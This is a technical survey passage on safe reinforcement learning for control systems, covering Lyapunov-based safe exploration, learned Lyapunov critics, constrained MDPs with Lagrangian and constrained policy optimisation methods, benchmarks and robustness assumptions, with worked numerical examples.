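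In each round, the algorithm first adjusts the controller to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty for failing the check. It then finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes. Next, it picks the state-action pair with the least certain outcome among those it can safely try, drives the system to that state with the current controller and applies the action. The measurement narrows the margins of error, so the next round can often certify a larger set. If an update shrinks the region, the algorithm can go back to the previous controller.

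An action is safe to try if the next state stays inside the level set even in the worst case. This rule is looser than the descent constraint. Suppose the level set runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and the system is at 0.5. The learner may try an action that moves the system to 0.55, which raises L, because the controller can bring it back from there. The level set serves the same purpose as the recoverable states of a safety filter.

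Berkenkamp and colleagues prove three results that hold simultaneously with a probability the designer chooses. Every certified level set lies inside the controller's true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of that region. After enough measurements, the learner can also safely try everything that could be tried by an ideal learner that starts from the same region and knows the effect of each action inside its safe set almost exactly. The number of measurements this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of state-action pairs on the grid that the ideal learner can reach.

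The proof assumes that the system has no random disturbances, that measurement noise is limited, and that L and the starting region are correct. The designer must also know how sharply the dynamics can change and how large and irregular the model's errors can be. The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that must solve an intractable optimisation problem. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee about how far the region will grow.

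Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on keeping a simulated pendulum upright, with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. Their rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the initial controller pushed too weakly. After 50 measurements, the certified safe region had grown but still lay inside the true one. The new controller, a neural network, performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell.

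The experiment used margins of error of two standard deviations because the theorem's margins made learning slow. Two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of errors at a single state. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the probability that all 20 stayed within their margins would be only 39 percent. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so the true probability is probably higher, but the experiment did not establish one for the whole region. The 95 percent figure therefore applies to each state separately, and the pendulum's perfect record was only observed in tests.

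Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) kept the statistical model but replaced the level set with planning. Their controller puts margins of error around each predicted trajectory and accepts only plans that end in a set from which safe actions remain available, much like a predictive safety filter. The system satisfies its constraints throughout learning with high probability. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart-pole.

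### How far the region can grow

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study the largest region that safe exploration can reach. They require only that the state stay within fixed limits forever, so they need no Lyapunov function and prove nothing about reaching a target.

Their model lists all the next states that could follow each state and action, given what the learner knows. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs whose states satisfy the limits. Every next state on a pair's list must also have an action in the zone, so the learner can always stay within the limits. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, and exploring a larger zone provides data that shorten the lists. The algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and shortening the lists until neither changes, a point that Yang and colleagues call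 the equilibrium of safe exploration.

The learner can collect data only inside the safe region, so the region can grow only if those data also limit what could happen outside it. This requires a limit on how quickly the dynamics change. Suppose next states can differ by at most 1.5 for each unit of distance between two state-action pairs. If one pair leads to state 3, a pair one unit away must lead to a state between 1.5 and 4.5. If all those states are in the safe region, the learner can add the second pair. If the engineer assumes a limit of 3 instead, the range is 0 to 6, and the second pair stays out if the region ends at 5.

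Yang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated mass moving along a line, whose dynamics have a true limit of 1.73. The zone reached its largest possible size after eight rounds, with no violations. They then raised the assumed limit.

| Assumed limit | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Raising the assumed limit from 1.90 to 2.00 stopped exploration almost at once. Too little exact knowledge at the start had a similar effect. The safe region reached 0.44 percent of its maximum when the learner knew the dynamics exactly within one unit of the resting state, and 100 percent when it knew them within two units. On a pendulum, the region reached 52 percent of its maximum, or 10 percent with a less precise initial model.

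Assuming too low a limit is more dangerous, because the algorithm may rule out the true next state, and the guarantee then fails. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high limit and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful. Each reduction brings the assumed limit closer to the true one, which the engineer usually doesn't know.

If the assumptions hold, this is a proof for a region and involves no probability, but it applies only to a finite grid of states. For the pendulum test, Yang and colleagues rounded the dynamics to the grid, so the proof covers the rounded pendulum. Extending it to a real pendulum would require an allowance for rounding errors.

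### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

A neural network can represent functions that a designer would struggle to write down. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train one alongside the policy, starting from random weights and without using the reward. This network, a *Lyapunov critic*, learns from pairs of successive states s and s′ in the learner's own trials. Its training minimises the loss

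average of [max(0, −L(s)) + max(0, (L(s′) − L(s))/Δt)] + L(target)²,

where Δt is the time between the two states. The first term penalises negative values of L, the second penalises any rise, and the last pulls the value at the target towards zero. If L rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in 0.05 seconds, that pair adds 1.2 to the sum. If L falls, the pair adds nothing.

The critic then affects the policy update, which penalizes actions that raised L by an amount that depends on how fast L rose, but gives no bonus to actions that lowered it. Unlike CALF, which also uses a critic as a Lyapunov function, this learner has no fallback controller.

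A true Lyapunov function always has a loss of zero, but a loss of zero does not prove that L is a Lyapunov function. For example, a function that is zero everywhere has a loss of zero but contains no information about the system. A less artificial example is 2 − E for the pendulum. Pushing in the direction of motion never raises 2 − E, so its loss would be zero on any set of samples with an energy of at most 2, but the rod can still stall 13 degrees from hanging and never reach the top.

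Samples can also miss the states where L rises. If these make up one ten-thousandth of the state space, 10,000 random samples have a 37 percent chance of missing all of them. Samples from the learner's own trials are not spread evenly, so they can leave out whole areas that the policy rarely visits.

In Chang and Gao's method, the critic describes the system under one policy, so it needs new trials after each policy update. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, reuse old data by giving the critic the action as well as the state. Their loss compares L(s, a), for the recorded action a, with L at the next state for the action the current policy would choose there. They also require L to fall at a minimum rate, which gives the all-zero function a positive loss. L cannot fall further at the target, so they train with this stricter loss and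 test with the original one.

Gill and Constantiescu added their critic to soft actor-critic and ran it ten times on a simulated pendulum that sometimes needs to swing up. Within 100,000 steps it reached a higher reward than four other learners, including Chang and Gao's, and needed the fewest steps. Its L also rose at fewer states along the simulated trajectories, but still rose at some. The loss covers only sampled states, so the pendulum result is an observation from tests, although Gill and Constantiescu treat a loss of zero as a stability certificate.

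### Checking every state

To prove that a learned function is a valid Lyapunov function, a verifier has to account for the points between samples. The grid check does this by requiring extra descent at each grid point, and it works for a neural network if there is a known limit on how sharply the network and the dynamics can change. Chang and Gao describe a similar grid for their critics, with spacing based on how quickly the rate of change of L can vary.

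Covering the gaps between grid points takes an even finer grid than the trillion-point one mentioned earlier for the three-joint arm. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem measures distance as the sum of the differences in all the variables. With that measure, a τ of 0.01, and six variables that each run from −1 to 1, the arm needs about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ grid points. Checking them at a billion per second would take about a year and a half. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ran their grid checks on systems with at most three variables.

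Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid that is fine only where necessary. In the example above, L falls by 0.75 at the edge (x = 1) and by 0.0675 near the target (x = 0.3), so the grid can be about eleven times as coarse at the edge. This greatly reduces the computation, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Chang and Gao instead use the *almost Lyapunov conditions*, an earlier theorem that lets L break the descent condition in small, separate patches. If each patch has a volume of at most ε, the system still ends up close to the target, but the certified region shrinks by an amount roughly proportional to ε^(1/n) in n dimensions. For patches with a volume of one millionth, ε^(1/n) is 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.1 in six. Keeping it at 0.001 in six dimensions would require patches with a volume of at most 10⁻¹⁸, so the verifier again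 needs an extremely fine grid.

Zhang and Fan's 2023 method learns only about the part of the state space that the system visits on its way to the goal. It starts from recorded demonstrations, which may come from an unstable controller. In each round, it learns the dynamics near the recorded states, then trains a control Lyapunov function and a controller on those states. The new controller runs more trials, and the added data reach closer to the goal because the controller lowers L. A penalty on large changes to the controller keeps the system near states that the learned model covers.

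Zhang and Fan tested this on systems including a detailed simulation of an F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables. Compared with earlier learning methods, their method halved the final distance to the goal and used 5 to 32 percent as many samples. The controller can be trusted only near the recorded states, and a gust could push the jet well away from them.

### A Lyapunov function from a fitted linear model

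Kushwaha and Biron avoid training a Lyapunov network by using a *Koopman model*, which adds quantities to the state until the dynamics become approximately linear. Suppose x becomes 0.9x at each step and y becomes 0.5y + x², which is not linear. Adding z = x² to the state makes the system linear, because z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z.

Few machines can be modelled exactly with a short list of quantities, so Kushwaha and Biron fitted approximate models with 7 to 22 quantities to data from a conventional controller with added noise. The linear-quadratic method that produced the robot arm's Lyapunov function then gives a quadratic L without further training. The learner's penalty for actions that would raise L depends on the worst quarter of cases in each batch.

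The stability proof applies to the fitted model, and Kushwaha and Biron say that the real system would need a separate analysis of the model's errors. Without control, the state of the fitted cart-pole model grew by 31 percent per step, which prevented the method from finding a solution, so they rescaled the model until the growth stopped. A real pole falls over without control, so the rescaled model leaves out part of the problem the controller has to solve.

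In their experiments, Kushwaha and Biron required only that L not increase. They describe the result as asymptotic stability, but a non-increasing L does not by itself prove convergence.

The detailed scores do not fully support the earlier claim that the penalised learners matched or beat ordinary ones on stabilisation tasks. On a simulated drone hovering in a vertical plane, the two penalised versions scored 7 and 9 percent lower than the ordinary learner, though the difference was within the spread between runs. The clearest gain was on the cart-pole, where some of the ordinary learner's runs collapsed and its average score was 106. The version that penalised the average violation scored 132 with almost no variation, but the one that penalised the worst quarter still had one collapse.

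### A probability from a limited number of trials

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, tried to obtain a stated probability of stability without a model or a grid. Their method runs M trials of T steps with a fixed policy and averages, over all the steps,

L(next state) − L(state) + α₃c(state),

where c is the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum c̄, and α₃ is a small positive constant. According to their theorem, if the average is at most −ε and the trials are long enough, the system is stable with a probability that approaches 1 as M grows. Stable here means that the average squared distance from the target goes to zero.

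However, the two conditions of the theorem cannot both hold. The changes in L over a trial add up to its last value minus its first. L always lies between 0 and α₂c̄, where α₂ is another constant in the theorem, so it falls by at most α₂c̄/T per step on average, and ε can be at most α₂c̄/T. But the condition on the length of the trials requires ε to be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T^(1−g), where g lies between 0 and 1, and this is always larger.

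The published settings are c̄ = 1000, α₃ = 0.005 and T = 250, and the formula for L makes α₂ at least 0.01. With α₂ at 0.01, L can fall by at most 0.04 per step on average, but the trial-length condition requires ε to be more than 0.06. A larger α₂ raises both numbers without removing the contradiction, so the theorem as stated cannot be used to certify any system.

On a simulated cart-pole, Han and colleagues' learner brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, while a standard policy-gradient learner left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging. They observed this in tests, and only from the starting positions they tried.

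### Protection during training

A guarantee for the final policy does not cover what happens during training. The methods differ as much in what happens during training as in the strength of their claims.

| Method | Strength of claim | What the claim covers | Protects training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Stated probability | Staying in the region of attraction | Yes |
| Koller and colleagues | Stated probability | Satisfying constraints | Yes |
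| Yang and colleagues | Proof for a region, on a grid | Staying within limits | Yes |
| Chang and Gao | Observed in tests, or a grid check of the final policy | Stability of the final policy | No |
| Gill and Constantiescu | Observed in tests | Performance and descent of the final policy | No |
| Zhang and Fan | Observed in tests | Reaching the goal from the tested starting states | No |
| Kushwaha and Biron | Proof for the fitted model, observed in tests for the simulator | Stability of the final policy | No |
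| Han and colleagues | Observed in tests | Stability of the final policy | No |

The methods that protect training all check an action before the system carries it out. They can do this because they start with a model whose errors they can bound and a region that is already safe. The other methods need less initial knowledge but correct the learner only after it has acted.

A Lyapunov penalty is often weakest at the start of training, when exploration is most dangerous. Chang and Gao's critic begins with random weights, so its early penalties are unrelated to the system's stability. Kushwaha and Biron have L before training begins, but they increase the weight on its penalty gradually from zero over the first 50,000 to 100,000 updates. Han and colleagues ended a training trial whenever the pole tilted by more than 20 degrees. On a real cart-pole, the pole would fall and someone would have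 to reset it.

If a learner like these keeps training on a real machine, each update produces a controller that nobody has checked. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm repeats the check after every update and collects data only inside the region where the latest controller passed.

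## Limits on expected cost during learning

Methods that protect a learner from the first trial onward all start with a model of the machine or a trusted controller. Much research on safe reinforcement learning requires less prior knowledge. The designer specifies which events are harmful and sets a limit on average harm, and the learner must find out from experience how to stay within that limit.

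### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard framework for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states, actions and a reward for doing the task, as before. The designer adds a safety cost c, for example 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle, and a budget d. The learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy

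J_C = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d.

Expected cost is an average over trials, so a policy can stay within the limit and still cause rare disasters. If 1 percent of trials cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 10, which meets a limit of 25. With discounting, a policy can meet the limit even if it crashes in every trial, because a crash that comes late enough adds almost nothing to the total.

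The best policy may use the whole budget. Suppose a robot can take a short route with an expected safety cost of 10 or a long route with none. With a budget of 5, the best policy takes the short route in half of the trials, chosen at random.

The designer also has to decide when the budget applies. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) say that ideally every policy would stay within the budget, including all those the learner tries during training. Many algorithms guarantee this only for the final policy.

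### Raising the price of violations

The simplest approach subtracts the safety cost, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, from the reward. A good value of λ is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With λ = 1 its safety costs were very high, and with λ = 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

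*Lagrangian methods* adjust the price during training. After each batch of trials, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)),

where K sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the learner is over budget and falls while it is under. Under certain assumptions the process converges to the best policy within the budget, but the proofs require the price to change more slowly than the policy. The learner may therefore go through many policies that break the budget before the price takes full effect.

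The cost overshoots because the multiplier λ starts to rise only after the cost exceeds the budget. Suppose a robot's reward and safety cost both equal its speed, the budget is 25, and each update changes the speed by 1 − λ. The multiplier starts at zero and changes at each update by K = 0.01 times the cost minus the budget, without going below zero. The speed climbs by 1 per update and passes 25 with the multiplier still at zero. The multiplier reaches 1, the value at which the robot stops speeding up, only when the cost is about 35. It keeps rising while the cost is over budget, and by the time the cost returns to 25 it is about 2, twice the value that would keep the speed constant. The robot therefore slows to about 15. The cost continues to swing between about 15 and 35 indefinitely, and each cycle takes about 63 updates.

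The price in this example depends only on the accumulated excess over the budget. Control engineers call such a rule *integral control*, and it tends to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues found overshoot or oscillation in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. To reduce it, they add two more terms from control engineering to the price, one proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is rising. In the example, a proportional term of 0.2 times the excess lowers the peak from 35 to about 29, after which the cost settles at 25 without dropping below it. The term for rising costs can act before the learner reaches the budget, and in one Safety Gym task it removed the overshoot.

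Raising K alone also damps the swings, but in Stooke and colleagues' tests a high K made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward. Adding the proportional term kept rewards high and reduced violations over a wide range of K.

Safety cost can also exceed its limit late in training. Under a Lagrangian method, Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its safety cost then rose faster than the method could raise the penalty. Starting with a very high penalty kept simpler robots within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward.

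Rare disasters also make it hard for the algorithm to estimate the average cost from a limited batch of trials. If 1 trial in 100 costs 1,000, the true average stays at 10, but the batch averages vary widely. With 20 trials per batch, 82 percent of batches contain no costly trial, and the penalty weight on cost falls after each of them. A batch with one costly trial has an average of 50, and the weight rises sharply.

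### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy within the safety cost limit, or close to it, instead of waiting for a penalty weight to settle. Each update uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and safety cost of nearby policies, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. A policy counts as nearby if its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ.

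The prediction can be wrong because the new policy visits different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If the algorithm solves each update exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change, over all states, in expected future safety cost from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

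With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400ε. If the safety cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy. For a budget of 25, the bound therefore improves on this limit only if ε is below about 0.05. Nobody knows ε in advance, and one badly affected state is enough to make it large.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within the budget, provided the first one is. It takes very small steps when γ is close to 1, so they give up this guarantee for faster learning. Their practical algorithm also approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates both from samples, so it can produce a policy that is over budget. If it then finds no nearby policy that meets the budget, it takes a step that only reduces the safety cost. To leave a margin for these errors, in most of their experiments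 they add to the safety cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

In simulated tests with point masses, four-legged robots and a simple humanoid, constrained policy optimisation brought the safety cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method often went too high or too low. These results are averages over 5 to 10 runs. Stooke and colleagues report that a later comparison on Safety Gym, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as constrained policy optimisation or better.

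*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) presents an algorithm that, in each update, first improves the reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one that meets the constraint. This avoids updates with no solution. In the paper's tests, the algorithm matched or outperformed earlier methods on both reward and constraint satisfaction.

### A Lyapunov function for the remaining budget

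A budget for a whole trial doesn't tell the learner what to do in any particular state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the budget into a condition on each state. They use a function L that works like an allowance. L(x) is the most safety cost that the learner may still expect to incur from state x onward. It is never negative, it is zero when the trial ends, and at the starting state it is at most the budget d. In every other state the policy must satisfy

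c(x) + average of L(next state) ≤ L(x).

The allowance must therefore be at least the current cost plus the average allowance at the next state. If a policy meets this condition in every state, adding up the inequalities over a trial shows that its expected total cost is at most the allowance L at the start, which is at most the budget d.

To build L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Suppose a robot crossing a grid may hit 5 obstacles on average, and its baseline policy hits 1 and takes 40 steps. They can spread the unused budget of 4 evenly over the 40 steps, which adds 0.1 per step. L is then the baseline's expected remaining hits plus 0.1 times its expected remaining steps, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 at the start.

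The new policy may choose actions that leave L, on average, up to 0.1 higher than the baseline's action would. A shortcut through one obstacle raises L by 1 and lowers it by 0.1 for each step it saves. If it saves nine steps, L is 0.1 higher, so the robot may always take it. If it saves four, L is 0.6 higher, so the robot may take it with probability at most 1/6. After each update, the new policy becomes the baseline and the algorithm computes L again.

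This L is also called a Lyapunov function, and its proofs resemble those used for stability, but it gives a different guarantee. Under Perkins and Barto's descent constraint, every action lowers L by a fixed amount until the system reaches its target. Chow's L only has to fall on average, by at least the safety cost of each step. A robot that stands still in a clear square satisfies this condition, and so can one whose L rises after an unlucky move. The proof assumes that every trial ends within a fixed time and does not show that the robot reaches its goal.

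The method needs a starting policy that meets the budget. Chow and colleagues suggest the policy with the lowest possible safety cost, which a planner can calculate if it knows the system. A learner without a model has to find a feasible policy by trial and error, and L gives no guarantee during that search. Stooke and colleagues point out that interior-point methods, which add a penalty that grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget, also typically assume a starting policy within it.

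The performance guarantee needs a further assumption, that the baseline is close enough to the best policy for L to allow that policy. Chow and colleagues say this is hard to check. They prove that with a known model and a finite number of states, each update of their policy-iteration algorithm produces a policy that stays within the budget and performs at least as well as the last. Neural network versions keep these properties only to the extent that their estimates are accurate.

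### Results on a grid and on simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid that a robot had to cross in as few moves as possible. Each move had a 5 percent chance of going in a random direction, and obstacles covered up to half of the grid. When the algorithms were given the model, the policy-iteration version always met the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. The Lagrangian method came close to the best possible performance on most grids but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more frequent. Four methods that replace the budget with a stricter rule also met the budget but hardly improved on the baseline.

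The researchers then removed the model and started the learners from a random policy, with a budget of 1 or 5 obstacles. Once the Lyapunov-based learners found a policy within the budget, all their later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian learners often earned less reward and broke the budget more often during training, even though the researchers had searched extensively for the best fixed penalty weight. These results are averages over 20 runs. A budget of 5 still lets the robot drive through five obstacles in an ordinary trial.

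The 2018 algorithms could not handle continuous actions, such as those of a robot arm or a wheeled robot. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, offer two ways to apply the condition to such actions. One adjusts the policy's parameters so that the condition holds on average over the states visited. This averaging loses much of the benefit of having a condition for each state, and the result is nearly the same as constrained policy optimisation. The other corrects each action just before the robot carries it out, using the formula from Dalal and colleagues' safety layer with L in place of a one-step prediction.

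On simulated running and gathering tasks, both versions quickly brought the safety cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian learners' cost fluctuated around it. Correcting the actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting the parameters.

In a harder test, a robot had to reach a goal up to 10 metres away using a laser scanner. Its safety cost was the energy of its collisions, with a budget of 100. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov-based learners reached the goal within the budget more often than the others, but every method's average collision energy was still above the budget when learning levelled off. The researchers attribute this to errors in the neural networks, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict.

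One of the trained policies then controlled a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office with people walking around. The robot avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stayed put when it found no clear path. The policy was trained in simulation, so this test does not show how safe the method would be when learning on real hardware.

### How benchmarks count violations

Safety Gym gives each learner a robot, a goal and a set of hazards that often lie on the way to the goal. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Touching a hazard adds to the safety cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, and each trial lasts 1,000 steps regardless. The benchmark therefore measures how often a learner does something forbidden, and a robot that in reality would have broken on the first contact keeps collecting data.

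A score for the final policy leaves out everything that happened on the way. Stooke and colleagues therefore add up the excess over the budget across all updates:

training violation = Σ max(0, J_C of each policy − d).

For the robot in the earlier example, policies with costs of 35, 15, 35 and 15 have an average cost of 25, which meets the budget, but the training violation is 20 because cautious policies do not cancel out dangerous ones. The measure still uses each policy's average cost, so it would be zero for a learner whose policies all cost 1,000 in one trial out of 100.

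*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that runs on the same physics simulator. Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even on the same tasks. For example, the experiments in *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks but changed how the learner represents the state to make the environment easier to model.

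The humanoid results from Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, described earlier, suggest that the gap between training and final scores remains.

These benchmarks favour learners that know nothing about the system. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers compare such learners with methods from control theory. It gives every method access to the system's equations and constraints. It can also apply the same disturbances to the commands, the measurements or the machine's mass for every method, so researchers can test how each performs when its model is wrong.

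### Limits on the chance and size of bad trials

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) limits the probability that a trial ever enters an unsafe state, rather than the average cost of a trial. The method adds a marker to the state that switches from 1 to 0 at the first violation, and it assigns a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state only if the marker was still 1 on entry. The total cost of a trial is then 1 if it ever became unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the average total equals the probability of an unsafe trial. Chow's method works unchanged with this cost.

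Huh and Yang also explore deliberately, because a cautious learner seldom visits the edge of the region it considers safe and its estimates there stay poor. They choose the riskiest policy that still meets the probability limit, which sends the learner to the edge and sometimes beyond it. If there are no estimation errors, every policy stays within the limit and the safe region never shrinks. This guarantee no longer holds when the method uses neural networks and replaces the condition with a penalty.

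A limit on the probability of a violation doesn't account for how severe the violation is. *Conditional value-at-risk* measures severity as the average cost of the worst trials, such as the worst 5 percent. The three policies in the table all have an average cost of 10.

| Policy | Trials above 25 | Average of the worst 5% | Worst trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial costs 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 trial in 10 costs 100 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
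| 1 trial in 100 costs 1,000 | 1% | 200 | 1,000 |

A rule that at most 5 percent of trials may cost more than 25 would allow the policy with the most severe accidents and reject the one with milder, more frequent accidents. A limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst 5 percent of trials would reject both. This limit is still weaker than a limit on the worst trial, because a policy that costs 10,000 in one trial in 10,000 and nothing in the others has a worst-5-percent average of only 20. Perkins and Barto's descent constraint limited the cost of the worst trial for the arm without disturbances.

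Tail measures also need more data, because few trials have outcomes in the tail. Algorithms that use these measures usually train a *distributional critic*, which estimates the whole range of future costs and how likely each is, instead of one average. Its estimate of the tail may be poor early in training, when the learner has had few bad outcomes.

### Directional constraints

A learner can avoid almost all violations during training if the designer supplies the constraints and the equations of motion. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ATACOM, a method that relies on this information and requires the system to satisfy every constraint at every moment. Unlike most safety filters, ATACOM reshapes the learner's actions continuously as the system approaches a limit.

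ATACOM measures the *slack*, the margin left before the system reaches a constraint, and shrinks the part of each command that changes this margin. For example, a learner might directly control the speed of a robot hand near a wall. In a simple version of the method, the hand approaches the wall at 99 percent of the commanded speed when it is 2 units away and at 10 percent when it is 0.1 units away. The original method also slows movement away from the wall, so at 0.1 units the hand retreats at a tenth of the commanded speed. The learner can get stuck near the boundary, which hurts exploration.

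Magliano and colleagues weaken a command only if it would bring the system closer to a limit. They first cancel the system's own drift towards the limit, then check the direction of the remaining command. With a perfect model, this keeps the original guarantee, because it leaves alone only commands that move the system away from the limit.

They tested the change in simulation on a robot arm playing air hockey, a simpler flat version of the same game, and a drone that followed a target around an obstacle. Each experiment had 15 runs. The learners with directional constraints learned faster than those with the original method, and both had close to zero violations throughout training. The directional learners had somewhat more violations in the first stage, when they moved more freely. On the air hockey arm, faster movements caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torque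 and the low-level controller.

An unconstrained learner failed to learn the full air hockey task because it could not use the information in the constraints. On the drone task and one version of the flat game, it ended with better task performance than the constrained learner, but its final policy still broke the constraints.

A variant of ATACOM learns the constraints from data and uses conditional value-at-risk to allow for uncertainty. Directional constraints sped up learning in one version of the flat game and made no clear difference in the other. Magliano and colleagues got the best results when they estimated the immediate constraint instead of the long-run risk, kept the safety threshold fixed, and removed the warm-up trials in which the learner had acted without constraints. Removing the warm-up accounted for most of the improvement in safety. Estimating only the immediate constraint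 suits this task because the learner commands speeds directly. In a system with inertia, like the car approaching a wall, a constraint based only on the current state would take effect too late.

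## The assumptions behind a stability guarantee

Limits on expected cost allow some bad trials. The descent constraint is meant to give a stronger guarantee. The argument is that the learner cannot do serious harm because every action available to it is stabilising. This argument depends on four assumptions.

- The model that the designer used to check the actions matches the machine.
- The controller knows the state of the machine.
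- The Lyapunov function L keeps falling while an action runs, as well as from one decision to the next.
- The task is to reach a target, stay there or follow a path, and nothing on the way is dangerous.

The method also assumes that the controller has to learn on the real machine. If learning in a simulator is enough, the trials can't harm anything and don't need a stability guarantee.

### The model matches the machine

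Perkins and Barto's pendulum and arm have no friction. Suppose the pendulum's real bearing resists motion with a torque of 0.1 times the speed. The energy then changes at the rate

dE/dt = ω(u − 0.1ω).

The half-strength energy law applies a torque of 0.1125, so whenever the rod moves faster than 1.125, friction removes more energy than the motor adds. L, which is 2 − E, then rises, although the designer had proved that this action could only lower it. If the learner keeps choosing this law, the energy levels off at about 1.1, with the rod swinging about 95 degrees to each side, and the trial never ends.

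With friction, the full-strength law still brings the energy to 2, but the coasting rule no longer guarantees that the rod reaches the top. A rod that passes horizontal with an energy of 2 and its motor off loses about 0.1 to friction and turns back about 25 degrees short. The rod is still guaranteed never to move dangerously fast, because friction can only remove energy, so the energy stays within its cap.

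A delay can do more damage. In the earlier system xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, the law u = −1.1x reduces the deviation to a tenth of its size at each step. If every command arrives one step late, the same law makes the state oscillate, with swings that grow by about 5 percent per step. The gentler law u = −0.7x still stabilises the delayed system, but x² no longer falls at every step. For example, if the state is 1 for two steps in a row, it then goes to 0.5, −0.1 and −0.47.

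Motor limits can also prevent descent far from the target, as in the doubling system earlier. If commands in the present system cannot exceed 1 in size, no action lowers x² once the state passes 5.

### Margins for model error

Perkins and Barto suggested handling such errors with a *robust control Lyapunov function*, a single function that works for a whole class of systems. They conjectured that if a designer knows which class the machine belongs to and can find such a function for that class, essentially the same method would give a safe learner.

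For example, suppose the designer knows only that the growth factor in the system above lies between 1.1 and 1.3. Under the law u = −kx, x² falls for every system in the class if k is between 0.3 and 2.1. This is only slightly narrower than the range with exact knowledge, 0.2 to 2.2. If the growth factor could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7, k must also lie between 0.7 and 1.7, which is half as wide as the range with exact knowledge. If it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, no k works for the whole class.

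A more general version adds a margin to the descent condition. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write it for a model whose predicted rate of change of the state is wrong by at most r. An action then qualifies if

predicted dL/dt ≤ −cL − r|∇L|,

where c is the required rate of decrease and |∇L| is the steepness of L at the current state. The last term is the most that the model error could add to dL/dt, so if the bound r is correct, the real L falls at the required rate.

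The margin reduces the controller's range. For the system dx/dt = x + u, with commands limited to 1, L = ½x² and c = 0.2, the condition requires a push of at least 1.1x + r towards zero at any positive x. The motor can provide this up to x = 0.91 without model error, but only up to 0.64 with r = 0.3, so the certified region shrinks by 30 percent. The margin also leaves the learner fewer actions to choose from, which adds to the loss of final performance that the descent constraint already causes.

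Very close to the target, the condition still requires a push of 0.3, which must change sign as soon as x does. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) avoids this by requiring descent only outside a small region around the target. The system then reaches the neighbourhood of the target and stays there, but may not settle at the target itself. For example, if dx/dt = −x + d, with an unknown disturbance d of magnitude at most 0.1, the state ends up within 0.1 of zero. A controller five times as strong would bring it within 0.02.

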